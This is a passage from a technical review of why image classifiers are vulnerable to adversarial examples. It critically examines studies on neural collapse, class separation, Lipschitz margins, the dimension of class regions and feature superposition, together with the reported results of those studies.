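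When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by the label the network gave them, the average representation in each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean centre of the predicted class. They also ran attacks that aimed each class at the next one in the list. Every attack succeeded, and the attacked images again pointed in nearly the same direction as the centre of the target class, although their distances from the overall mean varied. Su and colleagues call this "cluster leaping".

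A change too small to notice thus moved representations across most of the gap between classes, so L must be very large in the direction of the attack. But Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely disturbed the clusters, so the network must strongly stretch only a few directions, along which random noise has only a small component.

The attacks affected earlier layers much less. Su and colleagues classified attacked images by the nearest class centre at each layer and got about 40% right in the early layers of ordinary networks. But the attacks targeted only the final output, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments with middle layers.

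Adversarially trained networks also collapsed. Their representations of clean and attacked training images gathered around the same class centres, with more spread among the attacked ones. TRADES, another training method that gives robust networks, penalises differences between a network's predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image. But Su and colleagues found that representations from TRADES were about ten times less collapsed, by their measures, than those from adversarial training, even though the network fitted the training data equally well.

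Strong collapse is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. These results are for training images. On test images, collapse was weaker in ordinary networks and weaker still in robust ones. The geometry is still used as a design goal. *3D-ANC* (2025), a defence for networks that recognise objects from three-dimensional point clouds, aims to improve robustness by spacing the class centres at equal angles.

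### Geometry-aware learning

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, aim for a moderate amount of separation. They first released the work in September 2025 and revised it in July 2026. Their method, geometry-aware learning, trains one layer at a time while the earlier layers stay frozen. Each layer minimises

loss = |d_between / d_within − α| + β × classification loss

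Here d_between is the mean squared distance between representations of images from different classes, and d_within is the same mean for images from the same class. The target ratio α is slightly above 1, and β sets the weight of the classification loss. Ren and colleagues compute that loss using a temporary readout with fixed random weights, and discard the readout once the layer is trained. They train a permanent readout after the last hidden layer.

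The paper's multi-class formula adds up the distances instead of averaging them, but a target near 1 makes sense only for averages. With ten equally common classes, pairs from different classes outnumber pairs from the same class by nine to one. The mean distance between classes can't be smaller than the mean distance within them, so a ratio of totals can't fall below 9.

#### Why a ratio of 1.1 can be enough

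In many dimensions, two classes can be well separated even when the mean squared distance between points in different classes is only 1.1 times that between points in the same class. Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud in 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every dimension. The mean squared distance is then 2,000 within a class and 2,200 between classes, and the extra 200 is the squared distance between the centres. The centres are therefore about 14 apart, and the best hyperplane misclassifies fewer than one point in a trillion.

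With fewer dimensions, the same ratio corresponds to much weaker separation between the classes. With 20 dimensions, the two means are 40 and 44, the centres are 2 apart, and the best hyperplane misclassifies 16% of points. Ren and colleagues report that variation becomes concentrated in fewer directions in the later layers of their networks, so the example with 1,000 dimensions is a best case for a layer of 1,000 units.

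#### Results and attacks

They trained their main networks, which had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images converted to greyscale and reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. They averaged the results over ten runs. The networks classified clean images about as accurately as a similar network trained in the usual way. As attacks grew stronger, their accuracy fell more slowly than the ordinary network's, and readouts from deeper layers were more robust than those from the first layer.

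The attacks were too weak to establish robustness. The main experiments used only the one-step FGSM attack and Gaussian noise, which isn't chosen to cause errors. These networks use tanh units, and the tanh function is almost flat for large inputs. If many units are in the flat part, the gradient at the clean image may poorly predict the effect of a larger change, and a one-step attack depends entirely on that gradient. PGD would be a better test, and it is easy to run on these networks because they are differentiable.

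Ren and colleagues attribute the robustness to smoothness. They ranked the directions in each layer by variance and found that, among the lower-ranked directions, variance fell faster in their networks than in the ordinary one. However, this measure uses only clean representations. The two versions of Alqithami's network have the same clean representations, and so the same variances, but one is far easier to attack.

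### Class-specific units and compact classes

Another experiment shows how misleading one-step attacks can be. *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) assigns each class its own block of units and penalises activity outside that block. In a 512-unit layer with 100 classes, each class gets five units.

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this network was more accurate than an ordinary one under Gaussian noise and under FGSM at strengths from 2/255 to 8/255. The two networks performed about equally under 20 steps of PGD, so an evaluation without PGD would have overstated the gain in robustness.

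Samanta and colleagues also prove that shifting the representation by less than a certain margin cannot change the label. Like the original argument, this guarantee does not limit how far a small change to the image can shift the representation.

The method does help when many training labels are wrong. With 90% of the CIFAR-100 training labels randomised, a linear classifier on the network's features reached 74.21% accuracy, compared with 52.74% for ordinary training.

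Alqithami used much stronger attacks and trained networks with a penalty that applies when the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them exceeds 90% of its initial value. On ImageNet-100, a version that adjusts the strength of the penalty during training raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 1.7 percentage points, to 73.4%. In earlier runs of the same project, AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

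This is good evidence that the more compact classes didn't make the network robust to attacks of that strength. It can't rule out a small benefit against weaker attacks, because 8/255 is enough to defeat almost any network without adversarial training. The penalty was also mild, since it targeted only a 10% reduction in relative spread.

### Projection removal

Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, add a class-separation step to training on attacked images. For each attacked image, they find the closest output vector from another class in the same training batch, then aim to remove the part of the image's own vector that points towards that neighbour. They do the same for the clean image.

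They used strong, standard attacks: PGD with 20 and 100 steps, another optimised attack and AutoAttack, all at 8/255. The table compares their method with MART, the adversarial training method they built on, and with squeeze training, another recent method. All the networks are ResNet-18s.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 80.70% | 54.02% | 47.49% |
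| CIFAR-10 | Projection removal | 81.26% | 54.82% | 49.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | Squeeze training | 83.10% | 54.62% | 50.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 55.03% | 30.32% | 25.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | Projection removal | 55.43% | 31.55% | 26.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | Squeeze training | 58.44% | 30.53% | 25.61% |
| SVHN | MART | 88.70% | 54.70% | 44.98% |
| SVHN | Projection removal | 90.18% | 56.61% | 48.35% |
| SVHN | Squeeze training | 90.68% | 56.35% | 50.54% |

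Projection removal improved on MART in every comparison in the table, by 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points under AutoAttack. Squeeze training was more robust to AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and had higher clean accuracy on all three datasets. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, projection removal's gain over MART under AutoAttack shrank to 0.23 points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD (32.34%) than after 20, which needs checking because more steps should normally make the attack stronger.

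Greater separation probably did not cause the gains, because the published formula subtracts a multiple of the image's own vector rather than its projection onto a neighbour's vector. Suppose an image's vector is (3, 1) and its neighbour's is (1, 2). Removing the projection, which is the part of (3, 1) that points towards the neighbour, would leave (2, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2). At full strength, the published formula instead gives (1.5, 0.5), which is half as long as the image's original vector but points in the same direction.

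Shortening a vector of output scores leaves the highest score highest, so it doesn't change the predicted label. Singh and colleagues argue that this shortening makes the network more robust because it lowers the Lipschitz constant of the last layer. But the shortening also shrinks the differences between the scores by the same factor, so the ratio of those differences to the constant stays the same.

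Shortening the vectors can still affect training because the loss depends on their length, but the effect is probably small. In the experiments, a strength setting of 0.001 made the subtraction a thousand times weaker than in the example. When Singh and colleagues varied this setting from 0.0001 to 0.1, accuracy under 20-step PGD stayed between 54.14% and 54.82%. Even the lowest accuracy is above MART's 54.02%, so some other difference in training may explain much of the gain. They didn't report a run with the setting at zero, which would have tested this directly.

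On attacked CIFAR-100 images, projection-removal training raised the Fisher score, which compares the spread between classes with the spread within them, from 0.13 to 0.46. The silhouette score rose only from −0.008 to 0.009. This score is 1 for perfectly separate clusters and near 0 when points are about as close to another class as to their own, so by this measure the classes remained thoroughly mixed.

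### Controlling the gap and the stretching together

The original argument suggests that a better approach is to widen the gap while limiting L. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that, in four image datasets, the distances between images from different classes were much larger than the changes that attacks usually make. A classifier that gives each image the label of the closest class would therefore be both accurate and robust. Changing an image by d changes its distance to any class by at most d, so this classifier never stretches distances. This shows that such a classifier exists, but it doesn't provide a way to learn one, because the classifier requires knowing every possible image of each class.

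*Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) proposes holding each layer's maximum stretch close to 1, so that L for the whole network is also about 1, and then training for a wide margin in the last hidden layer. Limiting each layer matters because the stretches can multiply. Ten layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 2 could together stretch them by a factor of up to 1,024. A gap of 10 would then guarantee robustness only to changes smaller than 0.005.

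A similar guarantee applies to the output scores. If an attack changes an image by ε in the ℓ2 norm, the vector of scores moves by at most Lε, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2 Lε. If the correct class scores 5 higher than any other and L is 10, no change to the image smaller than about 0.35 can alter the predicted label.

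*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes a training method from 2018 that uses this guarantee. During training, the method raises the score of every wrong class by the most an attack could gain, so the correct class has to win by a wider margin. Multiplying the scores by ten also multiplies this increase by ten, so the network can't meet the requirement just by rescaling its scores.

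One difficulty is that L describes the worst stretching anywhere, even far from any real image. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proves that a perfectly robust network can have an arbitrarily large L, provided it stretches distances only slightly near the data. Forcing L down everywhere can also reduce accuracy. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) limits this loss by penalising L mainly along vulnerable directions, but acknowledges that its bounds can still be too conservative because they cover all inputs.

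Adversarial training seems to reduce stretching near the data even without an explicit limit on it. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) measured how much outputs changed relative to small changes in the input, and found smaller values in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, though, its own training method produced a relatively large value and still gave the highest accuracy on the worst-case images. As the rescaling example shows, stretching is informative only relative to the gap.

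#### When the gap does indicate robustness

Within a single robust network, the gap between the two highest scores can be a good guide to which images are vulnerable. This gap approximates an image's distance to the decision boundary in the last hidden layer. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) studied adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each of 10,000 test images, they searched for the smallest change that altered the label and compared its size with the gap.

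In most of the networks, images with a larger score difference also needed a larger change. The rank correlation reached 0.86, which means the two measures put about 93% of image pairs in the same order. The relationship was much weaker in two CIFAR-10 networks, although both had been trained for robustness.

This comparison avoids the scaling problem because all the images pass through the same network, so multiplying its scores by ten would leave their order unchanged. The result doesn't support comparing score differences between networks, and it doesn't extend to ordinary networks, where almost every image is vulnerable. Ngnawé and colleagues explain that a limit on L wouldn't guarantee the relationship. The limit only caps the score difference for an image at a given distance from the boundary, so an image farther away can still have a smaller score difference.

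### Generalizing to new classes

Separating classes very well can also have a drawback unrelated to attacks. Chou, Le and colleagues found that very rich training made networks less useful for new classes. In a March 2026 study of generalization failures, Chou and colleagues asked whether the geometry of the original classes alone can predict this drawback, using two of the GLUE quantities, effective dimension and effective utility.

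Chou and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 using two training algorithms and different learning rates, weight penalties and random initializations. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and scored between 88% and 95% on the test images. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its representations of classes from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

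Networks with similar CIFAR-10 accuracy performed very differently on the new classes. Lower effective dimension and lower effective utility each predicted worse results more consistently than CIFAR-10 accuracy or measures of neural collapse did. Chou and colleagues suggest that an overly compact network relies on a small set of features specialised for its original classes. The relationship holds only among trained networks with similar accuracy, since untrained networks also have high-dimensional classes but perform poorly.

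They next examined 20 ImageNet architectures, each with an older set of weights and a newer set that had higher ImageNet accuracy. For 14 architectures in their results table, both geometric measures ranked the same set higher, and in 13 of these it was the older one. (They give the number as 15, but their reported totals match 14.) Across nine other image datasets, the higher-ranked weights did better in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy would have been right in only about a third of these comparisons.

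The difference was large for RegNet_Y 1.6GF, a mid-sized network. Its newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.95% to 80.88% but lowered effective dimension from 11.06 to 8.60. Accuracy at recognising types of aircraft fell from 42.75% to 25.86%. The method also had clear failures, including the largest vision transformer, for which it was right on only one of nine datasets.

Transfer to new classes and adversarial robustness are different properties. A transfer test trains a new readout on unaltered images of unfamiliar classes, whereas an adversarial test keeps the classes and readout fixed while an attacker searches for the most damaging change to each image. Chou and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so their result doesn't show whether compact classes are easier to attack. They did test CIFAR-10 images with ordinary corruptions such as noise and pixelation, but the link with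 compactness didn't hold for those images, and accuracy on clean images was the best predictor.

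## Are inputs close to wrong classes because class regions have too many dimensions?

A classifier labels every possible image, including pure noise, so each class corresponds to a region of input space. Photographs of the class occupy only a small part of that region, so measurements on photographs can miss the rest. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that the rest of the region explains adversarial examples, because it extends in so many directions that almost any image lies close to it.

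They define the region of class c as the set of images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they take four steps:

1. Start from a noise image in which every pixel value is random, between 0 and 1.
2. Change the image in the direction that most increases the logarithm of the probability of class c.
3. Reset any value that has gone below 0 or above 1 to the nearer limit.
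4. Repeat the last two steps until the probability exceeds 0.9.

With an ordinary network, the finished images still look like noise to a person.

### Two measures of dimension

The *participation ratio* measures how evenly a cloud's variance is spread over its directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions,

participation ratio = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

The participation ratio is 1 when all the variance lies in one direction, and it equals the number of dimensions when every direction has the same variance. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give (4 + 1 + 1)²/(4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2. For a Gaussian cloud, the participation ratio equals 2(m/s)², the effective number of dimensions computed earlier from squared distances.

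The *two-nearest-neighbour method* estimates dimension from local distances, as local intrinsic dimensionality does. For each point, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. If the points fill d dimensions evenly, this ratio exceeds a given value μ (at least 1) with probability μ⁻ᵈ. In 10 dimensions, 39% of points have a ratio above 1.1, compared with 15% in 20 dimensions. The estimate is the d that best fits the observed ratios.

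The number of points required for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d. Salvatore and colleagues found that their estimates for class regions were still rising at a million samples, so these values are lower bounds. The table compares the regions with photographs of the same classes.

| Network | Input dimensions | Region, participation ratio | Region, two-neighbour | Photographs, participation ratio | Photographs, two-neighbour |
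|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images of cats | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – | about 20 | – |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so each region consists of images whose representations have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with a caption's representation. Photographs usually reach only about 0.3 with a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", so the region excludes most photographs of what the caption describes. A caption of random letters gave about the same dimension as a real one, which suggests that the estimate depends little on the caption's meaning.

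Neither measure gives the dimension in the strict sense. A network's probabilities change continuously with the image, so any image above the threshold is surrounded by a small neighbourhood of images that are also above it. The region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in every network, robust or not. The participation ratio can be far lower because it gives little weight to directions with little variance. If a cloud has a variance of 18 in ten directions and noise with a variance of 0.01 in all 3,072, its participation ratio is only 13.7.

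### From dimension to distance

To link dimension to distance, Salvatore and colleagues model a class region as an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D input dimensions and has no thickness in the others. The ellipsoid's centre and the test image are random points whose coordinates are uniform between 0 and 1. Each coordinate has a variance of 1/12, so the mean squared difference between the two points is 1/6 per coordinate.

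In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no thickness, nothing reduces this difference. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers part of that distance. This gives

expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. For CIFAR-10 images, D is 3,072. The simulations used semi-axes between 6 and 30, and the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

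At full dimension, the formula gives a smaller squared distance than the simulation. R is about 19.3 and √512 is about 22.6, so the formula gives about 11. It treats the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R, but the ellipsoid's short axes leave its surface farther from the image. The squared distance to the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself is about 50, which agrees with the simulation.

A squared distance of 50 is still much larger than the usual attack can cover. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.74, a squared distance of only about 3. The model therefore explains why distance might fall as dimension rises, but not why changes as small as 8/255 succeed.

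The result also depends on the size of the ellipsoid, because high dimension brings a region close to other images only if the region is also large. A ball of radius 1 has the full 3,072 dimensions, yet its squared distance from a random image is about (22.6 − 1)², or 467.

A region can be close to nearly all noise images while containing very few of them. Suppose a network labels an image "bright" if its average pixel value is higher than that of 99.9% of noise images. The average of 3,072 random values varies so little that raising every value by about 4/255 moves a typical noise image into the region. The boundary restricts only one direction, so the region's participation ratio is about 3,071. A person who judged average brightness accurately would draw the same boundary. A high dimension and a short distance from noise therefore don't by themselves show that a network and people disagree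 about a class.

### The test on 18 networks

If the account is right, more robust networks should have class regions that are lower in dimension and farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant networks. Their plots show both trends, but the researchers don't report correlation coefficients. The squared distance the sampler moved from its starting noise was near zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones.

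The sampler doesn't search for the nearest point of the region, so these distances are upper estimates. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) separates whether a small change can take an input out of its class from whether a particular procedure finds that change. It also defines the share of the data that a change of a given size could take across the boundary, which is closer to robust accuracy than either dimension or average distance is. The framework is structural, so it doesn't establish whether dimension is the reason inputs are close to wrong classes.

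The main test started from noise, but robustness concerns photographs. Salvatore and colleagues also started from photographs of other classes and aimed for the truck region. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, but the two were strongly correlated across networks.

Even in the most robust networks, class regions had an average participation ratio of about 250 and a two-neighbour estimate of about 150, far above the values for photographs. The principal directions of samples from these regions matched those of natural images barely better than random directions would.

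Samples were recognisable only in a few regions of unusually low dimension. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples looked like deer, dogs and horses, and the regions for those classes had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140 respectively. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and no samples were recognisable. A network can therefore be substantially robust even when its regions have participation ratios close to those of an ordinary network.

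On ImageNet, the networks showed the same two trends.

### What else could produce the trends?

The starting noise can largely determine the participation ratio. A million unoptimised noise images would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 in 3,072 dimensions and about 131,000 in 150,528, close to the values for the ordinary networks. If the sampler has to move each noise image only slightly, the finished images have almost the same variances as the noise, whatever the shape of the region.

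A sampler that started from photographs and made equally small changes would probably give a participation ratio close to that of the photographs. The estimate of 3,060 therefore confirms that the region comes close to noise images throughout the input space, but it is weak evidence about the region as a whole.

The method also creates part of the link between dimension and distance, because images that stay close to their starting noise always have a high participation ratio. In the most robust networks, the sampler moves the images much farther, so the starting noise has less influence. The lower ratios in these networks are therefore better evidence that the regions really differ.

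The confidence threshold of 0.9 is also a problem, because it selects unusually confident predictions in a robust network but typical ones in a standard network. On test images they classify correctly, robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of 60–70%, while standard networks often give it at least 95%.

Rescaling the output scores can change the region without changing any label. With two classes, a score difference of 1 gives the preferred class a probability of 73%, and multiplying the scores by 3 raises this to 95%. More images then pass the threshold, although robust accuracy stays the same. The same scaling problem affected the gap between classes. Researchers could reduce it by setting each network's threshold according to its usual confidence on photographs.

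The sampling procedure also varied. Salvatore and colleagues sometimes had to add noise or momentum to the search, mostly for the more robust networks. The search failed for one class in each of two networks.

Even without these problems, the trend would not show that lower dimension causes robustness. Adversarial training could make a network robust and shrink its high-confidence regions as a side effect. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension of its regions. Training a network to do that directly, without attacked images, would be a stronger test.

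#### An earlier result in the opposite direction

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured similar regions by a different method and found that higher dimension was associated with *more* robustness. Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli worked on both studies.

The earlier method relies on the fact that two random flat spaces usually meet only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space containing them. In three dimensions, for example, a random line usually meets a plane but misses another line. Fort and colleagues searched random flat slices of input space for an image that the network assigned to the target class with 50% probability. If slices need d* dimensions for the search to succeed, the class region has an effective dimension of D − d*, where D is the dimension of input space. In an ordinary CIFAR-10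 network, every class region had more than 3,000 dimensions.

Class regions had more dimensions in wider networks and in networks trained on more data, and fewer when the training labels were random. Networks with higher-dimensional regions lost less accuracy under random noise and did better on 15 kinds of corruption. Averaging the predictions of several networks was an exception, since it improved performance but lowered the dimension.

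The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the earlier one tested noise and corruptions instead of attacks. A class region that extends widely around its own class's images helps the network tolerate noise, but one that extends close to other classes' images makes attacks easier. The region's dimension alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so it is a poor training target unless researchers also measure where the region lies.

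### Features that share directions

A rival explanation is that the cause lies in the network's internal representations. It assumes that a layer represents each feature, meaning a property of the input, as a direction. A layer with 100 units can have at most 100 perpendicular directions. *Superposition* means that the layer represents more features than it has units, so some of their directions must overlap.

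If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, then a later layer that reads feature j along its direction gets

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. This extra term is called interference. It is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them together. If 300 other features each have an overlap of 0.1 with feature j, the best attack changes the reading by √(1 + 300 × 0.01) = 2 times as much as it could if all the directions were perpendicular.

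*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) measured this effect in small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended the experiment to stronger attacks, using networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often the features occurred, because a network can pack rare features more tightly. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per unit, but dipped when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit. In the example they examined, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

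Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classification with artificial inputs. Each input contained numerical evidence for each class, and the correct class was the one with the largest total, so they could check whether an attack had fooled the network or changed the correct answer. The networks compressed the evidence into a few units before classifying the input.

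| Classes per unit | Robust accuracy with 2 units | Robust accuracy with 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.8% | 87.2% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 59.0% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 33.5% |

When the network had as many units as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks fooled it. The differences in the table can't be due to the number of classes alone, since the network with 20 classes and five units was more robust than the one with eight classes and two units.

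Successful attacks also pointed in nearly the direction the theory predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which is the best direction of attack in any linear network, with or without superposition.

The transfer experiments are more informative. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the inputs were correlated, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

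#### Overlapping directions and overlapping sets

The overlap between two feature directions is an angle, whereas the overlap between two class sets depends on where their points lie, so either can occur without the other. In neural collapse, the directions of the class centres are not perpendicular, but no two classes overlap. Two Gaussian classes centred at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, have centres in perpendicular directions but share about 48% of their probability mass.

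Total variation distance, nearest neighbours and the other measures of set overlap therefore can't test for superposition. Testing for it requires the feature directions, which researchers know in toy models but have to estimate in the hidden layers of trained networks.

A representation's number of dimensions also differs from that of a class region in input space. The network that labels images "bright" needs only one unit, but its class region has a participation ratio of about 3,071. Salvatore and colleagues argue that inputs are close to wrong classes because *input regions* have too many dimensions. Superposition becomes more likely when the *representation* has few dimensions, and both explanations could hold for the same network.

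#### Evidence from trained networks

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. The output weights for each class give that class's direction in the layer. An attack that changed a prediction from truck to car also changed the scores of unrelated classes, such as horse and ship. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten.

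Tightening the layer didn't make the networks clearly more vulnerable. In their review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026), Shi, Li and colleagues point out that adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat. In these networks, overlap predicted which other classes an attack would affect, but not how easily the attack would succeed.

Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18 networks with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpreted this as a sign of less superposition, but robust networks might have simpler activity for other reasons. They couldn't directly change superposition in a trained ResNet18, so they couldn't test whether it made the networks less robust.

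Another measure based on sparse autoencoders gave a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculated each learned feature's share pᵢ of the total activity, then the effective number of features:

effective features = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active features count as four, but the count falls to one if a single feature accounts for all the activity. If superposition caused vulnerability, adversarial training should lower this count. Bereska and colleagues found that it could rise as robustness improved, particularly when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, though it fell for harder tasks or smaller networks. Both studies depend on how well a sparse autoencoder recovers the network's real features, so they may disagree because of their measures.

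Shi and colleagues conclude that overlapping directions can cause vulnerability in controlled examples, but that nobody has established how often they do so in deep networks or whether vulnerability requires them. Researchers have also yet to show that reducing overlap in a network of fixed size can make it more robust without lowering its accuracy on its task. In the clearest experiment, Stevinson and colleagues removed the overlap by giving the network as many units as classes, which also increased its capacity.
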